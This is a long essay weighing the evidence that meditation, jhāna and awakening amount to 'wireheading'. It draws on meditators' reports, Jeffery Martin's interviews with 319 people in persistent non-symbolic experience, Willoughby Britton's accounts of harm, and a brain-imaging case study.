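lsusr describes letting go of desire as a permanent change that happened in an instant. To one reader, this sounded as if practice had killed the person who used to live in that body. lsusr answered cheerfully that what remained was nicer than the person it replaced. The reader then asked what evidence of this lsusr had had beforehand, and how anyone could get such evidence before doing something irreversible.

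lsusr mentioned the traditional teaching that insight makes people more compassionate, adding that Buddhists often exaggerate it into the claim that awakened people are perfect. The practical advice was to try a little meditation and see whether you like where it is leading. This works if a small amount of practice is a fair sample of a large amount. It works less well if the important change comes all at once, or if the practice has already begun to alter what the person likes.

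An example with invented numbers illustrates how much early evidence could be worth. Suppose that, by people's current values, awakening would be a gain of 10 for nine in ten of them and a loss of 60 for the tenth. The expected value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 3, so a person who had to decide today should go ahead. If she could first find out which group she belonged to, she would go ahead only if she was among the nine, raising the expected value to 0.9 × 10 = 9. She should therefore be willing to give up as much as 9 − 3 = 6 to find out.

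Being able to reverse the change would be almost as good, because she could try it and go back. But if the change made her content with any outcome, she would no longer want to go back, so the ability would be useless if she alone decided when to use it. To avoid this, the nurse could write down in advance what she would count as a failure, such as missing a patient's symptoms or no longer visiting her father. She could then ask a colleague and a sister, neither of whom meditates, to tell her in a year whether any of it had happened, and agree beforehand to stop practising if it had.

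## What meditators report about bliss and equanimity

People who are unsure about a practice can also ask those who have done it. Jhāna, a state of deep meditative absorption, most resembles stimulation by an electrode, because some meditators say they can produce intense pleasure within seconds.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, explains how this might work in *Meditative States As Feedback Loops* (2017). Holding attention on a pleasant sensation feels nice, which adds a little pleasure, and the added pleasure feels nice in turn. The loop resembles a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker, except that it produces bliss instead of a howl. Alexander suggests that other people never start the loop because they can't concentrate hard enough. Suppose each second of unbroken attention raised the pleasure by a tenth. After 24 seconds it would be about ten times as strong, but someone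 whose attention lapsed every three seconds would never get beyond 1.33 times the original level.

### Bliss that people forget to use

The best-known reports come from Nick Cammarata, an AI safety researcher who first reached jhāna in 2021. On Twitter he described it as "clean joy" and the "freest of free lunches", as quoted in the magazine Asterisk. Bajekal reports in *My Week at the Buzzy Meditation Retreat That Promises Bliss on Demand* (2024) that after about 1,000 hours of solo practice, he could turn on the joy in ten seconds and keep it for five hours.

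Alexander wrote about these posts in 2022 because they didn't fit what he knew about reward. Cammarata rated jhāna far above sex, yet he kept a normal job and social life and often forgot that jhāna was an option. Alexander asked his readers how many minutes away a town with unlimited free food, sex, entertainment and friends would have to be before they went there less than once a week. Cammarata could reach jhāna in seconds. He described liking it enormously but hardly wanting it, whereas Olds's rat seems to have strongly wanted the stimulation and perhaps liked it little.

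In *Highlights From The Comments On Jhanas*, Alexander counted 21 commenters who said they had experienced jhāna and 7 who were fairly sure that it wasn't real as described. One doubter compared the meditators to people who claim to have telekinesis, arguing that nobody else can check what they feel and that they win admiration without demonstrating anything difficult.

Alexander answered that we take people's word for it when they say they have migraines or that the drug MDMA feels wonderful. Intense pleasure, unlike speaking to the dead, wouldn't break the laws of physics. He also mentioned Dostoevsky, whose epileptic seizures began with a few seconds of bliss. Dostoevsky wrote that one would gladly give up ten years of life for those seconds.

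This is a good reason to believe that some people feel great bliss in meditation, but it doesn't show how many do. A few commenters had found jhāna much milder. Several teachers had told one commenter that he had reached it, but to him it felt "kinda nice". Another got a more reliable lift from doing well at work.

Teachers also disagree about which states count as jhāna. Tina Rasmussen, who co-wrote a book on jhāna, told Bajekal that some popular courses teach pleasant states that fall short of it, as hot water falls short of steam. If she is right, we can infer little about the stronger states from the fact that people don't get hooked on the weaker ones.

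### Why the bliss seems not to be addictive

Stephen Zerfas, who co-founded Jhourney, a company that teaches jhāna on retreats, thinks jhāna isn't addictive because it raises dopamine slowly. A neuroscientist colleague had told him that drugs are more addictive the faster they raise dopamine. But Zerfas inferred the slow rise from the absence of addiction and gave no measurements. Another reader suggested that jhāna acts like a slow-release drug because it takes so much meditation to reach. A meditator called Steven replied that he could enter jhāna in a second or less.

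Reward prediction error may explain more. Once a meditator has learned to expect the bliss, it may feel as good as before, but it no longer surprises her and so no longer strengthens the habit of seeking it. But Olds's rat kept pressing the lever even though it could surely predict the electrical current too.

Buddhists would say that less craving is one of the causes of jhāna, so the question reverses cause and effect. One experienced meditator described seeing a wave of pleasure approach, grasping for it and losing it. If that is typical, jhāna is like a lever that stops working when the rat wants the current too much, so no rat could become addicted to it. But this safeguard may weaken with skill, since people like Steven can enter jhāna whenever they choose.

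In *Pure Pleasure Isn't What You Want, or, Notes on the Jhānas*, the writer Sasha Chapin argues that people want things like security, company, purpose and novelty rather than pleasure itself, which usually comes when they get them. He compares pleasure by itself to a pile of sugar cubes offered in place of apple pie. Chapin can reliably reach the fifth jhāna, and he recalls that jhāna was the core of his practice for two months before it bored him. He now returns to it once or twice a month.

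He thinks drugs are addictive partly because of what people combine them with. A friend of his cut down on alcohol after drinking some beers in a brightly lit room with nothing else to do. The friend felt a little buzzy, then disoriented, then anxious, and concluded that alcohol was "kind of dumb."

Chapin is probably right about his own boredom, but the rats worked to exhaustion for a current that came with no company or purpose. According to Gómez-Emilsson, people with electrodes feel compelled to press the button when they are suffering, but can put it off and do other things when they already feel good. Cammarata believes he was happier than 99% of people before he found jhāna, and Chapin couldn't reach it until he got over his self-hatred. Jhāna may therefore look harmless partly because the people most likely to press a pleasure button all day have trouble reaching it.

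Jhāna also does not reliably replace other pleasures. Alexander noted that several famous meditation teachers have had sex scandals, although they could presumably all enter the first jhāna. At least one had taught courses on it.

### Jhāna in about twenty hours

Nadia Asparouhova, a writer, had meditated for perhaps 30 hours when Jhourney invited her to a retreat in March 2024. She wrote about it for Asterisk and later listed her practice hours in *How to do the jhanas* (2024). She thought about her child, let the joy build, and entered the first jhāna in less than an hour. She reached the fourth after 5.5 hours and the seventh after 14.25. She went home on the fourth day, having practised for 14.75 hours. On a second retreat in June, she practised for another 6.75 hours and reached cessation, for a total of 21.5 hours across the two retreats.

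The first jhāna soon became too much for Asparouhova. Within two days it felt sickly sweet, and she kept slipping into it by accident, "grinning like a fool". She pleaded for help in her evening log, and another meditator assured her that her nervous system would adjust. By the next day it had. For a short time she was like the nurse with the electrode, because her delight had little to do with what was happening around her. But the nurse would have been glad of her delight, whereas Asparouhova could still judge hers while she was feeling it, and she wanted it to stop.

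After that retreat, colours seemed brighter and setbacks bothered her less. After cessation, she lost interest in practising jhāna and compared the feeling to having finished a video game. Cammarata, who also rarely practises now, compares jhāna to drinking when you are thirsty, where the first gulps are wonderful and then your mind moves on.

*I did a jhana meditation retreat in 2024 with Jhourney* describes another customer's less favorable experience. The writer found that joy produced on purpose was like a lesser version of a warm bath. The emotions the writer usually enjoys come with a sense of "endorsement" because they respond to something real, and the joy produced on purpose lacked it. Philosophers have argued that pleasure of this kind is missing something, and this writer felt the lack firsthand and found the pleasure weaker because of it.

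The same writer went to the retreat partly to find out whether jhāna makes people care less about the world. One facilitator said that being able to summon happiness raises doubts about whether happiness is worth pursuing, and that it affects motivation in strange and perhaps undesirable ways. He also said that he had no life or hobbies and meditated constantly. Of all these people, he sounds most like Olds's rat. But the writer didn't know what meditation had replaced in the facilitator's life, and two hours a day of good feeling could be a great improvement for someone who had been miserable.

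### How to wirehead well

Alexander's commenters also argued about whether anyone should want such bliss. One called jhāna worthless, since a person could spend an eon in it and come out no wiser. Another, who thinks that morality is about maximising pleasure, suspected that people who could enter jhāna had a duty to spend much more time there. Gómez-Emilsson, who co-founded the Qualia Research Institute, where Cammarata first heard of jhāna, sympathises with the second view. He accepts the word "wireheading" and asks how people could be happy all the time without ruining their lives. He describes three ways to get it wrong:

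- They can ignore the brain's negative feedback. Each dose of a drug then works less well than the last, and withdrawal brings on the opposite feeling.
- They can remove the feedback, as electrodes apparently do, and get stuck. Stimulants show the danger, because they reinforce whatever a person happens to be doing. Someone on methamphetamine may repeat one enjoyable task for tens of hours.
- They can become "pure replicators", beings that put everything into surviving and reproducing and don't care how they or anyone else feels.

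His own design relies on three kinds of euphoria. Fast euphoria is energetic, like the feeling during exercise. Slow euphoria is relaxed, like the feeling of a hug. Spiritual euphoria comes with a changed sense of the big picture. He would rewire the brain so that feeling one kind temporarily dulls it and makes the next easier to feel, from fast to spiritual to slow and back to fast. He imagines a genetically engineered couple, Leona and Link, who work with zest in the morning, explore strange states of mind in the afternoon and relax deeply at night. They are never tempted to stay in one state, because each state soon stops being the most rewarding.

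Gómez-Emilsson adds that successful wireheads would need to keep learning, have an accurate picture of the world, be able to leave any state, and be able to make other people happier. These conditions rule out the nurse's electrode, but Leona's feelings would still follow the clock. If a friend died at noon, she would still be due for an afternoon of spiritual euphoria, and she would know only from her beliefs that something was wrong. The design would be safer if good news strengthened her euphoria and bad news weakened it, because she would then feel the difference.

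In 2016 he doubted that meditation could do this for most people, and he expected drugs, electrical stimulation and genetic changes to play a part. A two-week retreat in 2021 made him more hopeful. *Buddhist Annealing* connects his design with the "seven factors of awakening", a traditional list of qualities that meditators cultivate. Meditators use one of these, mindfulness, to notice which of the others they need. They can emphasise investigation, energy and joy when sluggish, or tranquillity, concentration and equanimity when restless. Together the factors keep the mind in a pleasant state that is neither too excited nor too dull, and he calls them a "natural way" to do wireheading properly.

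A sympathetic practitioner applies the critics' word to a central Buddhist teaching. The word fits in its broad sense, because a meditator who adjusts these factors is steering her feelings directly. But she does it because meditation works best in that zone, just as a student might drink coffee to read. The practitioner's comparison also concerns a balance that she has to keep adjusting, whereas awakening is supposed to last without that effort.

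### Watching friends die in the mind's eye

The later jhānas and awakening itself have more to do with equanimity than with bliss, which sounds disappointing to many people. Alexander's *In What Sense Is Life Suffering?* (2025) describes the worry that nirvana would be "an endless gray mist of bare okayness".

Halfway through his second ten-day retreat, Stefan Torges reached a calm so deep that it felt like being at the bottom of the sea (*Notes on equanimity from the inside*, 2026). He had already experienced joy and bliss on the retreat, and he clearly preferred equanimity to both, though not because it was more pleasurable. His back hurt, and that was somehow all right. He felt no urge to spread the state to others and no loss when it ended. He thinks Gloor's tranquilism explains this better than hedonism does.

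One meditator reported that at one point his mind produced images of all his friends dying horribly, and he watched the images without any distress. Perhaps for the first time, he felt that nothing needed to change, and rating some states of the world above others stopped making sense to him.

This is the most troubling detail in any of these reports, but it doesn't show that Torges had stopped caring about his friends. They were safe, and distress over an imaginary death doesn't protect anyone. A more informative test would have been a phone call during the retreat to say that one of them was in hospital. Whether he left to help would have shown whether equanimity had removed only his suffering or his concern for them as well. His description of having no reflex to fix anything is consistent with both. After the retreat, he still wanted other beings to be free from suffering and wanted to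 work towards it, but the project felt "less tight".

Torges can't tell whether this was a step towards wisdom. He writes that craving may distort everyday consciousness, or that attachment may be part of what makes us human. Some people might call the same change growth, and others might call it value drift, a gradual change in values that the earlier self would not have wanted.

A LessWrong commenter objected more bluntly that being able to make your mind do something doesn't make it good to do. The commenter had also sometimes felt at ease with the idea of dying, but saw no reason to trust those moods over the far more frequent ones of strongly wanting to live. The commenter suggested asking which states fit into a story about one's life that one endorses on reflection. Equanimity would lose badly if each state got a vote in proportion to the time spent in it, but the commenter didn't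 really propose settling the question that way, since a rare state can be the clearest one.

In a reply collected with *Notes on equanimity from the inside*, one reader suggested that the states we feel most driven to seek, such as compulsions, are often not the best ones. A future being that explored many states of mind might enter an extremely compelling one and never leave. A wireheading electrode poses this danger, but equanimity as Torges describes it does not.

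The other reply came from Dawn Drescher, who spent 2025 in a milder equanimity and loved it, but missed being driven. Towards the end of the year, Drescher deliberately cultivated more energetic feelings and became much more driven again. This is mildly reassuring, because someone who feels no need to prolong a state is free to leave it, while the nurse with the electrode would not want to.

Drescher also interviewed M.E. Thomas, who has always been equanimous and sees serious drawbacks in it, including paralysis over decisions, a worse memory for both past events and future plans, and difficulty relating to other people. Since she has never lived any other way, it is hard to know how much equanimity contributes to these problems. But another reader, who practises in a different tradition, reported that openness brings a strong desire to act. A critic therefore can't tell from a report of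 equanimity how the person will behave.

### How far to trust a report

Torges is confident about how the state felt, including that he had pain without suffering. He reasonably gives less weight to his impression that he was seeing the world more clearly. People on psychedelic drugs often have the same impression, sometimes while hallucinating.

Meditators' reports of how they felt can be wrong, because people embellish their memories or use one word for different feelings. A meditator is still in the best position to know how she felt, but she has no such advantage in knowing whether her judgement improved, since the state she is assessing may have produced her sense of clarity.

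Somebody has to compare a meditator's judgement with the facts to find out whether it is accurate. One of Alexander's commenters passed on an account of such a test. During an apparent out-of-body experience, a person tried to name a playing card that a friend had drawn at random and placed out of sight on top of a shelf. The guess was wrong. The experience may have been as vivid as the person said, but the person was not seeing the room from the ceiling. Alexander agrees that many meditators become convinced of supernatural effects, and that even careful ones who know how weak the evidence is find the feeling hard to dismiss.

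Commercial interests make the reports harder to weigh. Cammarata is a minor investor in Jhourney, which advertised its August 2026 retreat in Massachusetts as "Life-Changing Meditation" and by 2026 charged around $5,000 for an in-person retreat. The company has claimed that about two-thirds of its participants reach jhāna. A commenter on *Speedrunning on demand bliss for improved productivity* calculated that the company's figures implied a transformative experience for about 40% of participants, found that hard to believe, and pointed to a $200 referral discount.

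Jhourney's staff also help decide what counts as jhāna. Zerfas confirmed to Asparouhova that she had reached the first two, and an instructor told Bajekal that her waves of laughter and contentment were what he usually thinks of as the first. For *Does meditation experience improve success with the jhanas?*, Asparouhova worked with the company to analyse 81 participants and found no significant correlation between earlier meditation and skill at jhāna. All the measures were self-reported. The neuroscientist Richard Davidson told Bajekal that without real scientific evidence nobody knows whether these states help people, and that attempts to make money from them should raise red flags.

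The people who write about jhāna are also an unusual group. *Jhana 0* describes a year of practice without reaching any jhāna, but most people in that position probably just stop. Bajekal spoke to a woman who spent about a month in intense alarm after an online retreat. Fellow meditators discouraged her from speaking out in case she damaged an exciting new company. Anyone who had withdrawn into bliss for good would have little reason to write about it, so they would be missing from the record too.

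## What interviewers and other people observed

Jeffery Martin sought out awakened people who would never have written about themselves, and also questioned the people who lived with them. He uses the term "persistent non-symbolic experience" (PNSE) for awakening and similar lasting states. Critics who argue that awakening is a form of self-wireheading took much of their evidence from his work.

### Interviews with 319 people

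*Clusters of Individuals Experiences form a Continuum of Persistent Non-Symbolic Experiences* (Martin, 2020) reports on 319 adults who said they had been in persistent non-symbolic experience (PNSE) for at least a year. Martin found the first participants through published literature and public documents, then asked them to recommend others. Each belonged to a community that accepted their claim. Most were American, 78% were men, and their average age was 54. About 14% had never meditated or practised contemplative prayer, so the findings aren't only about meditation.

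Martin met each person, usually at home, and most interviews lasted 6 to 12 hours. He asked about their sense of self, thoughts, emotions, perception and memory, and repeated questions in different forms to see whether the answers agreed. He built his categories from what people told him rather than testing a hypothesis fixed in advance. He calls these categories "locations" because "stages" would imply that some are better than others. About 95% of participants were in the first four locations, with most in Location 1 and fewer in each one after it.

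| Location | Sense of self | Emotions | Sense of making decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Larger than before, but still individual | Positive and negative, though the negative ones pass quickly | Present |
| 2 | Often no observer separate from what is observed | Increasingly positive | Weak, and weaker with time |
| 3 | Merging with God or an all-pervasive consciousness | A constant blend of compassion, joy and love | Present |
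| 4 | No individual self | Usually none, though some feel frustration | Absent |

People in all four locations felt that life was fundamentally okay, whatever their circumstances. Those in Location 3 sound most like wireheads, in the sense of people whose pleasure is directly stimulated, since they felt joy nearly all the time and often said the world could not be other than it was. But even in Location 3 the death of a child could reduce a person's peace for a while, and in Location 1 a death in the family could suppress it for days, whereas such a death would not have changed how the nurse with the electrode felt.

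People in Location 4 are closer to what the meditators mean by "wirehead", which is numbing. They usually felt no emotions, yet those who had come from earlier locations said that their well-being had increased, which extra pleasure can't explain. One man in Location 4 noticed his eyes turn towards women sunbathing on a college lawn, but nothing further arose. He guessed that the eye movement was a reflex built into his nervous system. He, at least, seems to have lost a common form of wanting.

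Almost all participants were glad of the change. But they tended to think their current location was the best one, even if they had argued for a different one earlier, and this was sometimes true of people who had moved forward and then back. A well-known Theravāda teacher in Location 2 insisted that a man without emotions or a sense of agency was just stuck in a jhāna. The teacher was so sure that he entered the jhāna himself and let Martin interview him there for comparison. He began to reconsider after one of his best students moved to the same condition as the man, and he later experienced it too. Participants' preference for their current location therefore gives us little help in deciding which condition is better.

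Martin also has a stake in these states. Life Itself, which interviewed him for a podcast, describes protocols he developed to bring people to "fundamental well-being" quickly and safely. This is a reason to be cautious about his more flattering findings, such as participants' belief that their problem-solving had improved, but it makes the unflattering ones more credible, since he had little to gain by reporting them. According to a LessWrong commenter who had watched interviews with Martin, he didn't try to reach PNSE himself until 2010, and he had finished most of the interviewing by the end of that year.

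### A doctor who reported peace after two deaths

Martin's first participant was a retired doctor in his sixties whom he had known for more than 20 years. Within a week, the man's father died, and then his sister. He was also having serious trouble with one of his children. Over dinner, he told Martin that he felt deeply peaceful and positive. Meanwhile, another researcher took the man's longtime girlfriend aside and asked her about signs of stress. She said that he was sleeping badly, his appetite was off, his mood had changed, his muscles were tenser, his sex drive was lower and his health was suffering. When Martin casually asked the doctor the same questions, he reported no stress and none of these signs, although he had been trained to spot them.

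The gap has two possible explanations. The doctor may have lost his distress and still known what was happening to him, as a trained disciple feels the first arrow without the second. Or practice may have altered the report he gave himself, so that he no longer knew he was under strain, which would be tampering with the reward channel. His feeling of peace fits both explanations. The missed symptoms favour the latter, because a man who had lost only his distress could have said, "I'm sleeping badly, and I'm at peace." But bereaved people who have never meditated can also fail to notice how badly they are sleeping, and Martin didn't compare the doctor with any of them. He also didn't measure the doctor's sleep, so he had only the girlfriend's account to set against the doctor's.

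Martin's team made follow-up visits to two other participants who seemed to be under great stress and found the same gap, so it appeared in all three people he checked. A defender of meditation on LessWrong pointed out that three is a small minority of the first 50 interviews, which an earlier version of the paper mainly drew on. But that comparison assumes the other 47 participants would have passed the same check, and Martin didn't give it to them. Three people are also too few to estimate a rate. Even if only 37% of highly stressed participants had the gap, three chosen at random would all have it about one time in twenty (0.37³ ≈ 0.05).

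The earlier version also contained two checks that Martin left out in 2020. Scott Alexander's *The PNSE Paper* (Slate Star Codex, 2019) quotes both. Many participants told Martin that PNSE had made them more aware of their bodies, so he arranged private yoga sessions for some of them. The instructor would put her hand on a tense muscle and ask the person to relax it, and the person would insist that it was already relaxed. This is more direct than the doctor's case because the instructor could feel the tension. Plenty of people who don't meditate would make the same mistake in a yoga class, but few of them would claim unusual bodily awareness.

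The other check is weaker. Some participants, all of them white men, believed they could no longer be racist or sexist. Martin had them take online tests of implicit bias, and each showed some bias. One of Alexander's readers, who defended the tests as a research tool, still thought it misguided to describe the results as racism or sexism. The men were probably overconfident, but these tests don't measure how they treat people.

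### Losing it under stress

Martin first looked into stress because of a woman who had lost PNSE after five years. She lost it soon after her father died, when her long marriage had ended and her son was not expected to live. She said she had felt her usual equanimity through all of this until it disappeared. If she was like the doctor, her calm may have hidden the strain from her until it was too late to act. The calm may also have been genuine, and events became too much for it.

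She was one of 17 people who told the project they had been in PNSE, for between one and 23 years, and then lost it. Nine lost it during an extremely stressful time, three after a brain injury or illness, and five for no reason they could name. These losses weaken lsusr's comparison of awakening to believing in gravity, which takes no effort to keep up but also survives grief. Most participants were nevertheless sure that PNSE could never be lost. When they heard of someone who had lost it, they often said the person had probably never fully had it, a reply that could be used to dismiss any counterexample.

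### What changed at work and at home

Many participants expected to have to explain themselves to their colleagues and were puzzled when nobody noticed anything. They kept their hobbies, politics and taste in food and clothes, and those who had been environmentalists usually still were. Other people mainly noticed a change in participants who had been depressed, because they could see that they were better. However, Martin relied on participants to tell him what their colleagues had noticed. If they overestimated their own bodily awareness, they could also have missed what other people thought of them.

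People who felt they made no decisions still did demanding work. One in Location 4 was a doctoral student, another a young professor, and a third an executive who sat on the boards of several institutions. Their work is evidence against the claim that awakening rewrites a person's utility function, since someone who had lost all preferences would struggle to build an academic career.

But some choices did change. Many people in Location 2 felt strongly that every situation had one correct option, and they chose it even when it made no sense or other people would disapprove. Participants in the early locations also found that some situations, often in their families, suppressed their peace. Some left, and a few got divorced. Others stayed until the reaction faded, which took from two weeks to seven years.

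We can't tell from either response whether practice had helped. Someone who ends a marriage to protect her inner peace may be treating a feeling as the goal, like Sotala's woman who avoids thinking about the dentist, or she may have realized that the marriage was bad. Someone who stays until the marriage no longer upsets her is better off if the upset came from a childhood injury, but she has lost a good reason to leave if it came from her husband's contempt.

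Memory is the clearest loss. Participants began forgetting appointments at Location 2, and the problem was severe by Location 4. They would reliably collect a child from school every day but miss a visit to the doctor. On his visits, Martin found reminder lists stuck to televisions, computer monitors and doors, and near toilets. People in Location 4 also believed they could hardly remember their own lives, but when he asked, they recalled as much as anyone else. Other participants misjudged themselves too, overestimating their awareness of their bodies.

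The participants consistently said they would rather keep PNSE than get their memory for appointments back. That could be a reasonable trade, since a parent who had been anxious for decades might gladly write more lists in exchange for peace of mind, and would have agreed to it beforehand. Still, the forgetting fits a suspicion raised by one of Alexander's readers, who wrote that adults can do a great deal by habit, so people in PNSE may do well in a familiar job and worse in a new one. Doctor's appointments, unlike daily school runs, are not a habit. Martin didn't follow anyone through a change of career to find out.

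A very small number of people went beyond Location 4, and some of them came to serious harm. Three were absent from work for so long that colleagues came looking, found them unconscious on their living room floors and called an ambulance. Martin warns that people at this end of the continuum tend to isolate themselves to go further. This is the closest thing in the paper to the rats that pressed a lever until they collapsed, although these people did not necessarily feel pleasure or expect to pass out.

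### "This is not enlightenment, it is wireheading"

In 2018 Valentine, a LessWrong writer, posted about his *kenshō*, a Zen term for an initial glimpse of awakening. He wrote that it had given him a skill he called Looking, which he couldn't explain to people who didn't already have it. A commenter replied by quoting the earlier version of Martin's paper on the doctor, the yoga sessions and the colleagues who noticed nothing. In the commenter's summary, people in PNSE lose their sense of self and agency, feel wonderful, and can't doubt that they are in touch with a deeper reality, but nobody else can see any change, except that extreme cases forget things and struggle with daily life. The commenter concluded, "This is not enlightenment, it is wireheading," but added that this applied only to PNSE as the paper describes it, and not to whatever Valentine meant.

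The lack of visible change is mostly evidence against wireheading, though the commenter counts it as evidence for it. Olds's hungry rat ignored its food, and the nurse with the electrode would neglect her patients. A person who still goes to work, votes as before and collects her child from school hasn't given up other good things for a feeling. The doctor and the yoga students are much better evidence of wireheading, because they were wrong about facts that mattered to them.

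Other readers asked what awakening was good for. cousin_it had read many reports by people who claimed enlightenment and better emotional skills, and saw no sign of those skills in how they wrote. Said Achmiz compared Valentine to someone who has invented a new baking technique and refuses to serve any cake. Valentine replied with a list of benefits, such as cutting through confusion far more easily. Achmiz found the list vague and impossible for anyone else to check.

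Valentine compared himself to the only person who understands mathematical proof, whose neighbours demand results in terms they already accept. A reader replied that the neighbours were being reasonable, because trying problems they can't yet solve shows people what mathematics is good for before they study it. The reader said Valentine could offer problems of that kind too.

One commenter routinely asked people who made strong claims for meditation to name someone who had taken up a practice, then done something good and impressive, and given the practice some of the credit. Of the roughly ten people asked, none named anyone. The best reply was that an awakened person might sensibly spend her life teaching meditation, which a sceptic wouldn't count as impressive.

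Even real achievements would be hard to attribute to awakening. Nick Cammarata has said that he became far more productive, but a commenter who looked at his published research couldn't see when it had changed. Sasha Chapin's writing seemed to attract less discussion than before, but the commenter was equally unsure about him because people were sharing fewer links of every kind at the time.

Small samples also make an effect hard to detect. Suppose 2 in 100 people do something impressive in a given decade and awakening raises this to 3 in 100, which would be a large effect. Among 20 awakened people, the expected number who do something impressive would be 0.6 instead of 0.4. Someone who knew all 20 would most likely see no examples in either case, so the ten people's failure to name one is only weak evidence that awakening doesn't help.

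### Falling in love and paranoid delusions

Valentine returned to the subject about five years later. He said he had written the post only four months after his insight, before he could talk about it clearly. He asked Achmiz what would count as cake for falling in love. Achmiz said that people from many cultures describe the feeling in similar ways, that observers describe similar changes in lovers' behaviour, and that these two kinds of account match, which establishes that falling in love is real. To show that it is also worthwhile, he would mention friends who had visibly become happier in long relationships. He then asked Valentine to do the same for having a paranoid delusion.

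His comparison is a good one. If 319 people describe PNSE in similar terms, it is probably a real condition, but people with paranoid delusions also resemble one another, so the similarity doesn't show whether PNSE is good for people. Finding that out requires observing what happens to those who have it.

Valentine said the awakened people he knows seem more alive and engaged, and put up with less nonsense. Nearly all of them also went through some kind of collapse afterwards, commonly a breakup, money trouble or physical illness. For most it was temporary, and they say they wouldn't change what happened, but some got stuck. He admits that he may be hearing mainly from those who came through it well. Colleagues would presumably notice a divorce or a bankruptcy, so either his friends had a rougher time than most of Martin's participants or the participants left out a lot.

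According to Valentine, the insight might make you "less functional" by your earlier standards, yet you would never want to undo it. That alone would also describe the nurse with the electrode, but he compares the insight to suddenly remembering that you have a beloved child you have been neglecting. A parent in that position already cared about the child and would have been horrified all along if she had known, so even a realistic agent would want to be reminded. Valentine is therefore claiming that awakening returns people to what they already cared about. A critic could test this by asking people to write down what they care about before they begin.

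### Why awakening might not show

Sotala replied to the critics in *My attempt to explain Looking, insight meditation, and enlightenment in non-mysterious terms*. He hadn't reached full enlightenment, but an experience had made it seem within reach, and based on that he expected many enlightened people to look much the same as before.

Sotala borrows the idea of cognitive fusion from a form of psychotherapy. A person who is fused with a thought takes it for a fact. Someone fused with her anger at her husband, for example, is sure that he is to blame. If she steps back, or "defuses", she can see that she is having an angry thought and ask whether it is true. Sotala felt that he had stepped back from his entire motivational system at once and could watch it run.

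Sotala argues that such a person wouldn't change herself, even if she seems free to change anything, because all her reasons for changing belong to the system she has stepped out of. That system keeps doing what it has learned to do, such as taking her to the shop for food, and she has no particular reason to stop it. A jealous man might see that his excuses for jealousy are arbitrary, but if he has also stepped back from the belief that arbitrary excuses are bad, he stays jealous without suffering from it. Similarly, someone who was trying to save the world keeps trying, and if she fails, her grief is intense but bearable.

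This explains why colleagues noticed nothing. Unchanged behavior is fine if the awakened person was already kind and sensible, but it would be worse for the jealous man's wife, who would still have to live with his jealous behavior. The explanation is also a problem for Sotala's side, because if awakening changes so little that others can see, they can't confirm that it did any good either.

The doctor's case is harder for Sotala to explain. If awakening removes only the urge to escape pain, the doctor should have felt his grief and noticed that he wasn't sleeping. Perhaps his practice had changed something else. The defender who mentioned the 3 out of 50 thought that some meditation methods do reduce awareness and that people could choose safer ones. Martin's participants had used many methods, and he didn't compare how often such mistakes occurred with each.

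On Slate Star Codex, Alexander points out that great unhappiness can be just as invisible. He knows people who are constantly miserable and sure that everyone can see them falling apart, yet they speak fluently, dress well and hold down stressful jobs. If extreme misery can be this hard to see, extreme peace may be too. He accepts that people in PNSE have an unusual inner life, much as he would believe 50 honest people who described a new mental disorder. But he doesn't think it has given them much willpower, productivity or self-knowledge.

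His readers disagreed about whether the doctor's condition would be desirable. One saw no point in sleeping badly for months without realising that something was wrong. Another distinguished between having a feeling that you can't identify and having no feeling at all, only its effects on your body and behaviour. This reader wanted to understand their negative feelings better but would be glad to have fewer of them, even if most of the bodily effects remained. Whether the doctor was better off without the feelings would depend on what he could have done about the strain. He couldn't bring back his father, but he could have rested or let his girlfriend look after him.

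### Parents who stopped feeling

Martin looked for people whose communities regarded them as awakened, while the psychologist Willoughby Britton and her team looked for people whom meditation had harmed. They visited retreats and asked the people in charge what had gone wrong there. Britton said every centre had at least a dozen horror stories. Psychotic breaks and cognitive problems were common and often temporary, but some lasted for years. One meditator who had practised letting go of concepts found that it was damaging even simple memories, such as what words mean.

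Other meditators told her that both their negative and positive emotions had faded. One parent of two young children still got them ready for bed and kissed them goodnight, but felt no emotional connection to them. "It was like I was dead," the parent said.

A neighbour watching the bedtime routine would probably have seen nothing wrong, just as Martin's participants thought that nobody noticed their peace. We can't tell from the routine whether a parent is serene or numb. But this parent knew what was missing and described it as a kind of death. People in Martin's Location 4 had also lost most of their emotions, but they were glad of it. Someone who could no longer mind the loss would have had no reason to tell Britton about it. She might have met Martin's criteria if she belonged to a community that called her condition awakening.

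What their parent felt would matter less to the children than whether she noticed when one of them was unhappy. Martin could have learned whether she noticed from a spouse or a teacher, by the method he used with the doctor's girlfriend.

It is also unclear how common such numbness is. A systematic review in the journal *Acta Psychiatrica Scandinavica* found adverse effects in 65% of the studies it covered, most often anxiety, depression and cognitive impairment. But this is a percentage of studies, not of meditators. If 20 studies followed 100 people each, and one person came to harm in each of 13 studies, the figure would be 65% of studies and 0.65% of people. Martin's figures have the opposite bias, because he recruited people who were still in PNSE and whose communities approved of it, so he was bound to meet few who regretted it.

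## Laboratory studies of reward, stress and motivation

Experimenters can avoid some of these selection problems by randomly choosing who meditates. They can also measure brain activity, hormones and choices instead of relying on what people report.

If meditation practice corrupts a person's reward signal, her brain's responses should depend less on what happens to her, so she should learn less well and make worse choices. If practice recalibrates the signal, she should overreact less but still learn from her mistakes and look after other people. A weaker reaction fits both predictions, so an experiment is most useful if it also measures whether she notices an event and adjusts to it.

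### Bliss in a brain scanner

Hagerty, Isaacs and colleagues (2013), in *Case Study of Ecstatic Meditation*, recorded one man's brain activity as he moved through the jhānas. In their subtitle, they call the result evidence of "self-stimulating a reward system". The man was 53 and had practised for about 6,000 hours over 17 years. They scanned him with fMRI, which uses blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity, first at rest, then as he concentrated on his breath, then for about two minutes in each of the second to fifth jhānas. He skipped the first jhāna because it made his head move.

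The researchers were especially interested in the nucleus accumbens, a small region deep in the brain that responds to food, sex, music and money. Its activity rose steeply in the second jhāna, which the man compared to unwrapping the birthday present he had most wanted. Activity dropped to near its resting level in the third jhāna and was lower still by the fifth.

The brain areas that control movement were less active than at rest, so the meditator was probably not using rhythmic movements, which can bring on ecstatic states. The areas for sight and hearing were also less active, so he was probably not replaying a happy memory. Hagerty and colleagues suggest a feedback loop between the nucleus accumbens and part of the frontal cortex, which sights and sounds would normally interrupt. This is similar to Scott Alexander's comparison with a microphone that picks up sound from its own loudspeaker.

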